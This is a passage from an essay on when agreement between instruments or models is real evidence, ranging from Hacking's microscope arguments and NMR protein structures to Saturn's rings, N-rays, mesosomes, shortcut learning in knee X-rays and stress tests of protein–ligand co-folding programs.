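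This calculation rules out chance, but the microscopes could still have agreed for some reason other than the dots being real. Both imaged the same slice, so if cutting it had produced the dots, both would have shown them. Agreement between methods protects only against errors they do not share. Biologists later learned this from mesosomes, which looked like structures in bacteria but were produced by preparing the samples.

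Hacking's second argument concerned how the grid is made. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, letter the squares, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished grid is barely visible to the naked eye, but any of a dozen kinds of microscope shows the same letters that its makers drew. Hacking thought nobody could seriously doubt that the tiny grid had those letters on it, since people had made it that way.

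His third argument was that biologists manipulate specimens under a microscope as well as look at them. They can push a fine glass needle into one part of a cell, turn a screw on a plunger large enough to hold, and watch fluid come out of the needle's tip. Seeing an effect they have just caused gives them more reason to believe that the cell is as it appears.

In Hacking's view, users didn't need a theory of the microscope for any of this. Most biologists know too little optics to satisfy a physicist. He also described a microscope that produced images of large molecules. Scientists at first thought the images were essentially shadows, and later decided they came from diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves. They went on believing the images even after changing their minds about how the microscope worked.

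Hacking's main argument still needs some theory. Skaer's result was convincing because electron transmission and fluorescence are different processes, which physicists know because they understand both fairly well. Someone with two sealed boxes who knew nothing about their contents could not tell whether they were independent instruments or copies of the same one. Somebody therefore needs to know enough about the two instruments to say that they are unlikely to make the same errors, though users don't need a full theory of either.

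### Van Fraassen's objection

Hacking was arguing against constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that someone can accept a scientific theory while believing only what it says about things people can perceive without instruments. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut could go and look at them, but the dots in a platelet do not, because they are too small to see with the naked eye from any distance.

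Van Fraassen replied to Hacking in 1985, and Kusch (2015) sets out his main objections in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen’s Recent Work*. Two microscopes might agree because people had calibrated them against each other. If the makers of the second had treated the first as the standard and adjusted theirs until the pictures matched, the match would be no coincidence. Van Fraassen also thought the argument from the grid was circular, because it relies on the photographic process having preserved the drawing, and part of the evidence for that is what people see when they look at the grid through a microscope.

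Kusch thinks these replies succeed, although he notes that most readers have not been persuaded. Seager (2022), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls van Fraassen's response "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying".

The point about calibration, though good in general, doesn't fit Skaer's experiment very well. A technician can adjust a microscope until it gives the expected picture of a familiar specimen, but that adjustment wouldn't determine where the dots appear in a platelet that nobody had examined before. Skaer also wanted the pictures to differ, so he had no motive to adjust anything until they matched.

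The grid is harder to defend, because Hacking himself says that people can check the manufacturing process with a microscope. But they can also shrink the drawing in stages and check the first few by eye. The last stages could still be wrong, but only if the process starts to fail just when the drawing becomes too small to see with the naked eye, and a dozen kinds of microscope all show the right letters anyway, which there is no reason to believe.

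The dispute then turned to what people see through a microscope. Paul Teller argued in 2001 that they see the object on the slide, such as a single-celled paramecium, and not a picture of it. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), van Fraassen answered that a microscope is better thought of as an engine that creates new things to look at than as a window. He compared its images to rainbows, which many people can see and photograph although there is no coloured arch in the sky. Someone who sees a tree reflected in a lake can also look at the tree and compare the two. Nobody can do that with a paramecium, so van Fraassen thinks it is reasonable to suspend judgement about whether the image resembles it.

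Marc Alspector-Kelly replied that a blood cell seen through a microscope behaves as a real object would, unlike a rainbow, which seems to move when the observer does. *Experience generalized* instead argues that human sight is a poor standard because it is prone to illusions of its own, and that what matters is whether a physical process connects the instrument to the thing being studied.

Most of this argument is about whether anyone should believe in things too small to see, and a biologist can use a microscope without settling that. But the calibration objection matters even to people who have no doubts about cells, because any two instruments that agree may do so because somebody calibrated them to match.

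### How NMR earned trust for protein structures

This question also arose for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, one of the main ways to find out how the atoms in a protein are arranged. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms behave like small magnets. They line up in a strong magnetic field, a pulse of radio waves disturbs them, and they give off radio waves as they return to alignment. The signal depends on which other atoms are nearby, so chemists can use it to work out distances within the protein. In the older method, X-ray crystallography, they work out the arrangement from how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays.

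Mitchell traces how NMR came to be trusted. An attempt in 1936 to detect a signal from lithium compounds failed. A 1941 report described a signal from the hydrogen in water, but the result was not repeatable enough. Felix Bloch's laboratory at Stanford and Edward Purcell's at Harvard both succeeded in 1946. The first NMR spectrum of a protein followed in 1957, a year before John Kendrew and Max Perutz published the first high-resolution protein structure from X-rays. In 1970 Kurt Wüthrich published a lecture showing that NMR and X-rays could yield similar structures, even though NMR used proteins in solution and the X-ray work used crystals. Mitchell presents this as the pivotal moment for NMR in protein research.

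Wüthrich's own account makes the agreement of 1970 look less independent. In his Nobel lecture, *NMR Studies of Structure and Function of Biological Macromolecules* (2002), he said that the early successes always added to an existing, rough X-ray structure of the same protein. Chemists needed that structure to interpret the ambiguous NMR signals available at the time, so NMR could not provide a fully independent check on it. NMR could still add something new. In the protein cytochrome c, for example, Wüthrich's group identified one of the chemical groups attached to the iron atom, which the X-ray structure of 1969 had not shown.

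Wüthrich presented the first protein structure from NMR in 1984, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Proteins and how to make them*. Some colleagues suspected that his group had modelled it on the known crystal structure of a related protein. This was a practical case of van Fraassen's objection. To settle the matter, Robert Huber, an X-ray crystallographer, proposed that his group and Wüthrich's each work out the structure of the same new protein, tendamistat, without relying on the other's result. The two structures, published in 1986, were almost identical.

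This comparison was much stronger evidence than the one in 1970. The methods relied on different physics, as Skaer's microscopes did, and neither group could have adjusted its answer to match the other's.

However, good instruments of different types do not always agree. Some proteins have loose ends that move freely in solution. In a crystal, neighbouring molecules may hold such an end in place, or it may not show up at all. The prion protein of cattle has a loose tail of about 100 amino acids, the units of a protein chain, and NMR can detect its movement. When NMR and crystallography disagree about a tail like this, it may be because the protein really is different in solution and in a crystal.

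### Training the same model twice

The closest equivalent to Regnault's test for a learned model is to train it again. Training usually involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples come in a random order. Two copies trained by the same method on the same data are like two thermometers of the same type, so they ought to agree.

Copies often get nearly the same score on the test set but behave differently in use. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and training method do not specify which of many possible functions the model learns.

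A model with two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies input *a* by one weight and input *b* by the other, then adds the results. In its only training example, both inputs are 2 and the correct output is 6, so any two weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, every adjustment changes both weights by the same amount. A copy that starts with weights of 1 and 0 therefore ends up with 2 and 1, while one that starts with 0 and 1 ends up with 1 and 2.

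The two copies give the same output whenever *a* and *b* are equal, so a test set with only such cases cannot distinguish them. But if *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, the first copy gives 4 and the second gives 2. If the true rule is three times *a*, the correct answer is 6 and both are wrong.

D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) and found it in large models. In one experiment, they trained several copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

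Duede cites this work as one reason a good test score cannot by itself justify trust in a model. He adds that bad copies are hard to discard because nobody can look inside a copy to see whether it relies on something that will hold up in use. Regnault, by contrast, knew what to vary because he knew that glass expands.

Even so, comparing retrained copies is an easy and useful check, and it works without labels, on cases where nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two copies disagree about 8% of a new batch of galaxies. At least one of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates on that batch add up to at least 8%, and at least one copy is wrong about 4% or more of the galaxies.

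If the copies agree, the astronomer learns much less. All of them may have learned the same shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what the model is meant to detect. The team could also make the copies agree perfectly by using the same random numbers every time. This would remove the disagreement without making any of the answers more accurate, much like requiring every thermometer maker to use the same glass.

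### When different models make the same mistakes

Agreement between models of different designs looks more like Hacking's case of the two microscopes. Its value as evidence depends on how often the models are wrong on the same cases.

Suppose two models each classify galaxies as spiral or not spiral, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%, so they agree in 82%. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 82, or about 1.2%, compared with 10% for either model alone.

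Now suppose the second model fails in half the cases where the first one does. Both are then wrong in 5% of cases, each is wrong alone in another 5%, and both are right in the remaining 85%. They agree in 90% of cases, and when they do, the chance that they are wrong is 5 in 90, or about 5.6%. The astronomer sees more agreement than before, but it is much weaker evidence that the models are right.

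Adding more models may not help. If every model misclassifies the same 5% of galaxies, perhaps because dust hides their spiral arms, a hundred models will agree on the wrong answer for those galaxies, just as two did.

Models trained on overlapping data are likely to share errors, because they learn from the same mislabelled examples, can pick up the same shortcuts, and have too few examples of the same rare types. Using models with different designs does not remove these problems, just as using a different brand of microscope would not have removed the damage to Skaer's slices.

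In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues studied how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. As models improve, each one may therefore become more reliable, while agreement between them may be weaker evidence that an answer is right than their separate error rates suggest.

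A team can measure this overlap only on cases where it already knows the answers. The overlap may be larger on unfamiliar cases, and the team cannot detect the increase from the models' agreement.

Researchers have also compared what happens inside models. A model turns each molecule it processes into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. Two models have similar representations if they treat the same molecules as alike, even when the numbers differ. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang, Li and colleagues compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The models differed widely in design and input format, but their representations were very similar. Among models that predict the forces between atoms, the better ones had more similar representations.

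One explanation is that the models all represent something true about matter, just as the two microscopes both detected real dots. The results for familiar molecules fit this explanation reasonably well, since the weaker models differed from each other as well as from the good ones. But for structures very unlike those in the training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. In those cases the models were alike because they shared the same limitations, which someone who measured only the similarity could mistake for a discovery.

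Van Fraassen's calibration objection was unlikely to apply to Skaer's microscopes, but it applies directly to learned models, because people train a model by adjusting it until its outputs match a standard. If two models are trained to match the same astronomers' labels, we should expect them to agree on similar galaxies, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the labels are right.

Convergence is still possible when a learned model is compared with a method that does not depend on the same data. Programs that predict protein structures, for instance, learn mostly from structures found by X-ray crystallography. Predicting the crystal structure of a new protein is a real test of such a program, because the answer was not in its training data. But because the program learned from proteins in crystals, it may also have learned any distortions that crystals introduce. A chemist looking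 for these distortions would do better to compare the program's prediction with an NMR measurement of the protein in solution than with the output of a second program trained on the same crystal structures.

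## Separating what is there from what the instrument adds

Two instruments can agree because they share a fault, and an instrument with a good record on familiar objects can still mislead on an unfamiliar one. When an unexpected feature appears in a reading, the observer therefore needs to find out whether it belongs to the object or is an artefact of the instrument, the sample preparation or the observer's own expectations.

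The basic method is to change one thing at a time, such as the object or the instrument. A feature that belongs to the object should change when the object does and stay the same when only something else changes. Astronomers could not change Saturn, which is partly why they took about sixty years to work out this way which of the features they saw were real and which came from their telescopes.

### Saturn's two companions

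In July 1610 Galileo saw Saturn as three round bodies in a row, almost touching, with the largest in the middle. People with weaker telescopes saw one long body shaped like an olive. According to van Helden's *The Study of Saturn's Rings, 1610-1675* (1970), Galileo had expected this and said that a telescope magnifying about 32 times would separate the three bodies.

Galileo was right that Saturn's olive shape came from poor telescopes, but the three bodies he saw were an artefact too. Saturn has a broad, thin ring. When we see it at a shallow angle, the arms that join its ends to the planet look too thin for a telescope like Galileo's to show, so only a patch of light appears on each side. Small patches look round from a distance, whatever their real shape.

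In May 1612 Galileo wrote that he had observed Saturn a thousand times and that nobody would ever see it change. Later that year the companions he had seen beside the planet vanished, because the ring had turned edge-on to the Earth. Galileo wondered whether they had been an illusion produced by his lenses. Valerio's argument about Jupiter suggests that the lenses alone had not produced them, since a flawed lens would have kept doing so. Saturn's appearance really had changed, although a telescope can register a change in a planet and still show the wrong shape.

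Jacob Christmann, a professor of logic at Heidelberg, provides a clearer example of the effects of a bad telescope. He saw Saturn as three bodies through one telescope and as four balls of fire through another, and in December he saw Jupiter break up in much the same way. Christmann concluded that Saturn's companions were a fantasy. The ones he saw probably were, since both planets appeared to break up, but this was no evidence about what Galileo had seen.

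The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens worked out in 1656 why Saturn's appearance changed, and published his explanation in 1659. A thin, tilted ring would look open, nearly closed or absent as Saturn moved around the Sun. The ring was invisible when Huygens had the idea, so he did not get it by seeing a ring more clearly than anyone else.

In 1660 the Roman telescope maker Divini and the Jesuit Honoré Fabri published an attack on Huygens. Fabri explained Saturn's appearances by two bright moons and two dark ones, all moving behind the planet. In 1657 and 1658, Divini had seen separate round bodies beside Saturn, while Huygens saw them joined to the planet. Divini argued that only a good telescope could have separated them, and that his telescopes were therefore better than Huygens's.

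Prince Leopold de' Medici gave the dispute to the Accademia del Cimento, which designed the reading tests for telescopes four years later. Its members built a model of Saturn with a ring, put it at the end of a gallery and lit it with four hidden torches. From about 70 metres away, the better of two telescopes showed a continuous streak of light on each side of the globe, while the worse one showed two separate little globes. A poor telescope could therefore make joined parts look separate, which made Divini's reasoning unsafe.

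The members could trace the fine connections between the globe and its companions, but they suspected that knowing the model's shape was affecting what they saw. So they asked people who had not seen the model up close, including some whom the report calls very ignorant, to each draw it alone from about 20 metres away. Almost all drew a disc between two small, separate balls. One man with very sharp eyesight drew the ring, and a few people drew strange shapes unlike anything in front of them.

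The members also built a model of Fabri's moons. It could reproduce the three bodies and the planet alone, but not the bright handles that observers saw at other times.

The trial showed that a ring could look like three bodies, which answered a serious objection to Huygens, but it could not show that Saturn had a ring. The members needed observations of Saturn for that. Carlo Dati proposed measuring the companions regularly, because a tilting ring would appear to change in width but not length, while Fabri's moons would change the length. Another member, Giovanni Borelli, checked old drawings by Pierre Gassendi, who never had a theory of Saturn to defend. In most of them, the distance between the companions' centres was the same, nine-quarters of the planet's diameter.

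That summer, most of the members also saw the planet's shadow on the ring, which only Huygens's theory could explain. They used one of Divini's telescopes, according to IMSS's *Italian Telescopes*. By about 1670, all the important astronomers in Europe had accepted the ring, after some changes to Huygens's version.

### Globules in every tissue

In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that muscle, nerve, skin and other animal tissues consisted of round globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. Other microscopists saw globules too, and some thought they were the basic units of living things.

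The uniform size of the globules seemed to support this idea, but a fault in the microscope could also produce globules of one size in every tissue. A simple lens focuses light from its edge closer in than light from its middle, so it spreads each bright point into a small disc with a halo. The size of the disc depends mainly on the lens and how the observer focuses it. A fibre with a slightly rough surface can then look like a string of beads.

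Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant who studied optics in his spare time, designed a better microscope in 1826. Its lenses combined two kinds of glass, which reduced coloured fringes and blur. In 1827 Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin used it to examine tissues and reported that muscle consisted of fibres. They could not find the globules that others had reported in the tissues. They also found that red blood cells, which many people had drawn as spheres, were discs with a hollow on each side.

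A disagreement between two microscopes does not alone show which one is wrong. Lister's was more credible partly because it showed finer detail on familiar test specimens, such as insect scales, and blur can easily make a fibre look like beads, while the reverse is much less likely. Lister also understood the fault he was correcting. In 1830 he explained how to space two lenses so that their errors cancelled, more than forty years before Abbe published a theory of how the microscope forms an image.

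Bad lenses explain only some of the globules. Others were real, including blood cells and drops of fat, and microscopists had mistakenly grouped them with the illusory ones because they all looked round.

### N-rays without a prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He detected it by eye in a dark room, where a small spark or a faintly glowing screen seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. Dozens of other people in France saw the effect, and some reported N-rays coming from human nerves and muscles. Several leading physicists in Germany and Britain tried the experiments and saw no brightening.

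These failures did not settle the matter, because the effect was faint and Blondlot's supporters could say that the critics lacked practice. Robert Wood, an American physicist, avoided this objection by testing the people who said they could see it. He visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*.

One experiment used an aluminium prism, which was supposed to spread N-rays into a spectrum as a glass prism spreads light. The observer moved a thin glowing strip across the spectrum and read off the positions where it brightened. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the same positions. If the prism had been producing the spectrum, removing it should have destroyed or moved the spectrum.

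The missing prism alone does not prove that there were no N-rays, because an observer who remembered the positions could have missed a real effect. Wood's other tests make that defence harder to sustain. He asked people to tell from the screen when his hand was blocking the rays, and they could not. In another experiment, a steel file was supposed to give off N-rays that helped an observer make out a dimly lit clock. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood, which supposedly gave off none, and the observer saw the clock just as well.

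Blondlot also had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with N-rays than without. A photograph doesn't depend on what an observer expects to see, but an assistant who knew the arrangement had moved the plate by hand between exposures. Wood pointed out that the assistant could have unintentionally exposed one side slightly longer.

The evidence for what happened in Nancy is largely Wood's own account, but Blondlot could have repeated the tests under blind conditions. A French scientific magazine proposed a blind test in which he would have to tell sealed boxes apart by their N-rays, but he declined.

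### Mesosomes and the preparation of the sample

Even a careful microscopist with a good instrument can see something that the preparation created. Electron microscopes work in a vacuum, so biologists traditionally treated cells with chemicals that fix their contents in place, then dried and sliced them. In 1953, according to WordDisk's *Mesosome*, George Chapman and James Hillier saw unfamiliar folded pockets of the cell membrane in bacteria prepared this way. Biologists later called these pockets mesosomes and in the 1960s suggested several functions for them, but by the late 1970s had concluded that the fixing chemicals produced them.

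The strongest evidence came from experiments that changed only the preparation. Biologists froze some bacteria rapidly, which holds a cell's contents in place without chemical fixatives, and found few mesosomes or none. Similar bacteria that they fixed with chemicals before freezing had large ones, so the chemicals were the likely cause.

Philosophers have argued about what this episode means for convergence, which they also call robustness. In 1993, the historian Nicolas Rasmussen presented it as a case where convergence failed, because agreement between techniques had supported the wrong answer. As Culp (1994) summarises his argument in *Defending Robustness*, microscopists spent 15 years treating pictures of bacteria prepared by a variety of techniques as support for mesosomes, then decided that mesosomes were artefacts. Even some frozen bacteria had seemed to contain them.

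Sylvia Culp replied that convergence gives the right answer if people apply it properly, by looking for agreement between techniques that rest on different assumptions. As biologists improved their methods, results from such techniques increasingly converged on the conclusion that untreated cells had no mesosomes.

Robert Hudson thinks convergence had little to do with what biologists concluded about mesosomes. In his account, they asked which procedures were reliable and believed their results, without counting how many methods agreed. Rasmussen had attacked philosophers for drawing general rules from such episodes, and Hudson defends the practice in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003).

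Hudson's description fits the freezing experiments well, because they were convincing for the way they isolated one suspect step. But his view is similar to Culp's, since both rely on the same knowledge. As with Skaer's two microscopes, agreement between techniques counts as evidence only if somebody knows enough about them to expect different errors from each, and Hudson thinks biologists used this same knowledge to judge reliability. In the 1960s they did not yet know enough about the fixing chemicals, so the agreement that Rasmussen describes misled them.

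### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

With learned models, the artifact people usually suspect is a shortcut. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately produced some absurd shortcuts by training small image-recognition networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The X-rays came from a long-running American study of arthritis, according to Dartmouth Health, the researchers' institution.

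The networks had AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, as quoted from the paper by Medical Independent (2025). For beer, the AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who avoids beer than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The networks more likely picked up differences in X-ray equipment and procedure, which correlated with differences between groups of patients, than any sign in the knee of what a patient drinks. Healthcare in Europe quotes Brandon Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

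Suppose two equally large clinics use different machines, and 70% of patients at the first clinic avoid beer, compared with 30% at the second. A model that detects only which machine was used, and nothing about the knee, gives every patient at the first clinic a higher score for avoiding beer. If we pick one patient who avoids beer and one who drinks it, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that the first comes from the first clinic and the second from the second, so the model ranks them correctly. There is a 42% chance that both come from the same clinic, in which case their scores are tied and a random guess is right half the time. The model's AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21, or 0.70.

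A held-out test set would not reveal that this model relies on which machine took the image, because the test images come from the same two clinics. If the researchers tested it only on patients from one clinic, who were all imaged on the same machine, the AUC would fall to 0.5. They could also cover the knee in every image. If the model still did well, it must be using something other than the knee, much as Blondlot's observer kept reporting the same results after the prism had been removed.

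Real medical models have had the same problem. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for detecting shortcuts, gives the example of models that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them. Such a model would do well on patients who already have a drain and could miss those who still need one.

Researchers often look for shortcuts with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a later discussion of the knee study, points out that the beans network's heat maps were spurious. A doctor who saw part of the knee highlighted might well have thought of a medical reason for it.

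Heat maps therefore need tests of their own. One is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and redraw the map. If it looks the same, it cannot be showing what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found that some popular kinds of heat map hardly changed. Doctors could also take a blind test, in which they try to tell maps from a model trained on a real disease from maps from a model trained on beer.

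Changing the image itself is more direct. *RoentMod*, a later project on chest X-rays, uses a second model to edit an X-ray so that it shows a chosen disease, without changing the rest of the patient's anatomy. If adding one disease also changes a diagnostic model's answer about an unrelated one, the diagnostic model is probably using a shortcut, and its developers can train it further on edited images to correct this. The method depends on the edit changing only the intended features. Because the editing model is also learned, somebody has to check its images for artefacts too.

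### Changing a protein's binding site

Chemists can make much more precise changes to a molecule than to a photograph. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, used this precision to test programs that predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

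These programs had done very well on ordinary tests. In one common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed over 93% of ligands within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the right position when it was told where the binding site was. A traditional physics-based program placed about 60% that accurately.

The main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the binding site help hold it in place. Masters and his colleagues made three different changes to the eleven amino acids closest to the ATP. First, they replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what held the ATP. Second, they replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. Third, they replaced each one with an amino acid as unlike the original as possible in size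 and polarity.

They also ran physical simulations of the altered proteins, which calculate the forces between atoms, to estimate how often the ATP would stay bound.

| Change to the binding site | ATP bound in simulation | Where the four programs put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the binding site |
| All glycine | 42% | In the same position, with small shifts |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Still in or near the site, sometimes overlapping the protein |
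| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | Still in the site, with little change in position |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it first appears. ATP should bind less well without the original amino acids, but it was still there 42% of the time in the simulation, so predicting that it would stay was not clearly a mistake. The other two changes are stronger evidence against the predictions, because they left the pocket with no room for the ATP and nothing to hold it there. Some of the predictions even had atoms occupying the same space.

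CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, so they might have memorized it. But three of the four programs behaved the same way with MEK1 and its ligand, which were not in the training data. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, got even the unaltered MEK1 wrong.

The team then made the same changes to 285 protein–ligand pairs, using only AlphaFold 3. Whichever change they made, more than half of the ligands that the program had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. The rest moved, so AlphaFold 3 was not ignoring the binding site completely. Its confidence scores were not much of a warning. Among predictions scoring above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the changes, compared with 78% before them.

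The programs' input is probably part of the explanation. Most programs first search databases for related proteins, whose sequences and shapes guide the prediction. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so after eleven are changed, the search still finds much the same relatives and the program gets much the same information. This works well for natural proteins, because close relatives usually bind similar molecules in similar places, but not for predicting whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding.

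These programs also place the ligand somewhere every time, even if it would not bind. Users have to rely on the confidence score to recognise such cases, so high scores for impossible structures are a serious fault.

Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. The team added small methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which should gradually prevent it from binding to its protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first addition, which the paper treats as the expected response. But in the simulations, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and binding fell to 6% only after the second. Chai-1 therefore seems to have moved the glucose too soon, while Boltz-1 moved it too little, leaving it near its original place even after all the additions.

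Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory. The simulations are a check with different sources of error, because they are based on physics rather than examples of bound ligands, but they are approximate. The results are therefore strongest where the simulation and ordinary chemistry agree that the ligand could not fit.

### Later tests and newer models

Later work found that AlphaFold 3 also predicts much the same overall shape for a protein after its sequence is changed. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, using the substitutions expected to do the most damage. With 40% replaced, the predicted shapes of single-chain proteins were on average still recognisably the same. With 20% replaced, AlphaFold 3's average confidence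 was 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a trustworthy prediction.

Feldman and his colleagues suspect that the program relies on memorised structures. But its predictions changed just as little for proteins that had no close relative in its training data, which does not fit simple memorisation very well. The predictions of ESMFold, a program that does not search for related proteins, changed much more between 20% and 40%. This gives some support to the idea that the search is partly responsible, although the two programs also differ in other ways. The study compared each new prediction with the program's original one, not with a measured structure, so ESMFold's greater sensitivity does not mean that its new predictions were right.

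Markus Lill, who co-wrote the binding-site study, wants developers to build physical laws into future models, according to University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*. Some have started to do this. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes an option in the Boltz programs that applies simple physical forces while they construct a structure. One of these forces pushes apart atoms that come too close, which should prevent the overlaps that were the most obvious sign of trouble in the altered binding sites. The program could still predict that a ligand binds when it no longer does, and without the overlaps that wrong prediction could look more plausible to users.

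There is better evidence about Boltz-2, which also predicts how tightly a ligand binds. *BoltzOmics* compared its predictions with laboratory measurements for four medically important proteins, in their normal and mutated forms. For the normal proteins, the correlation between prediction and measurement was about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the mutated ones it fell to between 0.48 and 0.60, but the correlation for physics-based programs was only about 0.4 or less. Boltz-2 therefore responds to mutations to some extent, and more accurately than those programs. The mutations were also more realistic than a binding site full of phenylalanine, so this result is probably a better guide to everyday use, though the binding-site experiment probably shows more about how the program can fail.

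In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) examined the range of shapes that Boltz-2 can produce for one protein. Real proteins move between several shapes and spend more time in some than in others. Boltz-2 builds each structure by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Hasyim repeatedly went back to an intermediate step, altered the noise slightly and let the program finish again, to find rare shapes and estimate how often the program would produce them. Many of the changes in shape were physically reasonable, but Boltz-2 too strongly favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that it has learned some physics and memorised some structures, a mixture that a yes-or-no answer to whether it "understands" binding would leave out.

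*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of current cofolding programs depends strongly on how similar a new case is to the training data, under every definition of success the researchers used.

Blind trials can at least stop anyone from fitting a model to the answers. OpenBind, a project that measures how molecules bind to proteins, opened one on 14 October 2026. Entrants have until 16 December to predict how 400 compounds bind to a Zika virus target, according to Blopig's *The First OpenBind Blind Challenge*. This will be a fair test of accuracy on new compounds, but all 400 bind, so a program could do well and still put a ligand into a pocket that no longer has room for one.

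## Relying on an instrument whose workings are hidden from its users

A user can test an instrument by changing one part at a time only if the parts are accessible. Often they are not, because the maker keeps the design secret or sells the instrument in a closed case. The user then has little to judge the instrument by except its readings and the maker's claims.

### Leeuwenhoek's little animals

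Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, made his own microscopes, each with one tiny lens clamped between two brass plates. In October 1676 he wrote to the Royal Society in London that he had seen vast numbers of living creatures in rainwater, well water and water in which pepper had soaked. He refused to explain how he saw the smallest ones. "That I keep for myself alone," he wrote, as quoted on the *Secrets* page of Lens on Leeuwenhoek, a website about his work.

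The Society's members had reason to be careful. According to *The unseen world* (Lane, 2015), its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, had published almost all of Leeuwenhoek's early letters. After Leeuwenhoek first mentioned little animals, in a letter of 1674, Oldenburg published only three of his next twelve letters, and those three didn't mention the animals. Christiaan Huygens, who had explained Saturn's ring, tried and failed to see some of what Leeuwenhoek described, and suspected that Leeuwenhoek had seen illusions.

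In February 1677 the Royal Society twice asked Leeuwenhoek for his method, and he described part of it. He drew water into a thin glass tube, which he treated as divided into 25 or more equal parts, and put it in front of the microscope. But he said he could see even smaller animals with other lenses and methods, which he would not share. He also sent statements from eight men who had looked through his microscopes, including two Lutheran pastors, a notary and a lawyer. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *1677* quotes the statement from Robert Gordon, a medical student, who reported seeing as many as 20,000 animals in a drop of pepper water the size of a millet grain.

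These statements were good evidence that Leeuwenhoek had not made the animals up, but weaker evidence that he had interpreted what he saw correctly, because the witnesses had looked at his samples through his lenses and would have seen any artefacts he did. The Society wanted someone to repeat the observation independently. Nehemiah Grew, a botanist and skilled microscopist, tried and failed, so it turned to Robert Hooke, whose book *Micrographia* had made him the best-known microscopist in England.

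Hooke needed three attempts to show the Society the tiny creatures Leeuwenhoek had reported. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke's Three Tries* reconstructs them from the Society's minutes. On 1 November 1677 he showed the members ordinary pump water in very thin glass tubes. He thought the tubes might be Leeuwenhoek's secret method, because a tube full of water also magnifies. Nobody saw any animals. A week later he brought a better microscope and rainwater in which pepper had soaked for two or three days, but again nobody saw any. On 15 November he used pepper that had soaked for nine or ten days, and Christopher Wren, Grew and the other members present all saw great numbers of tiny creatures swimming. The minutes record that nobody doubted the discovery any longer.

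Hooke later listed the explanations he had considered for his failures. His microscope might have been worse than Leeuwenhoek's, November might have been the wrong season, or Holland might have had more of these animals than England. But Hooke had been certain that his microscope could show things much smaller than the animals Leeuwenhoek described, so he thought it more likely that they had not grown yet, and he waited a few days before looking again.

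Hooke's success was stronger evidence than the eight statements because he used his own microscope and his own pepper water, and published his method. He still did not know how Leeuwenhoek made his best lenses, but he no longer needed to know that to support the basic claim. The Society still depended on Leeuwenhoek's word for anything beyond what Hooke had seen. When Thomas Molyneux visited Delft for the Society in 1685, Leeuwenhoek told him that he had better microscopes that nobody else alive had looked through, but would not let him see them. Molyneux reported that he could only take this on trust.

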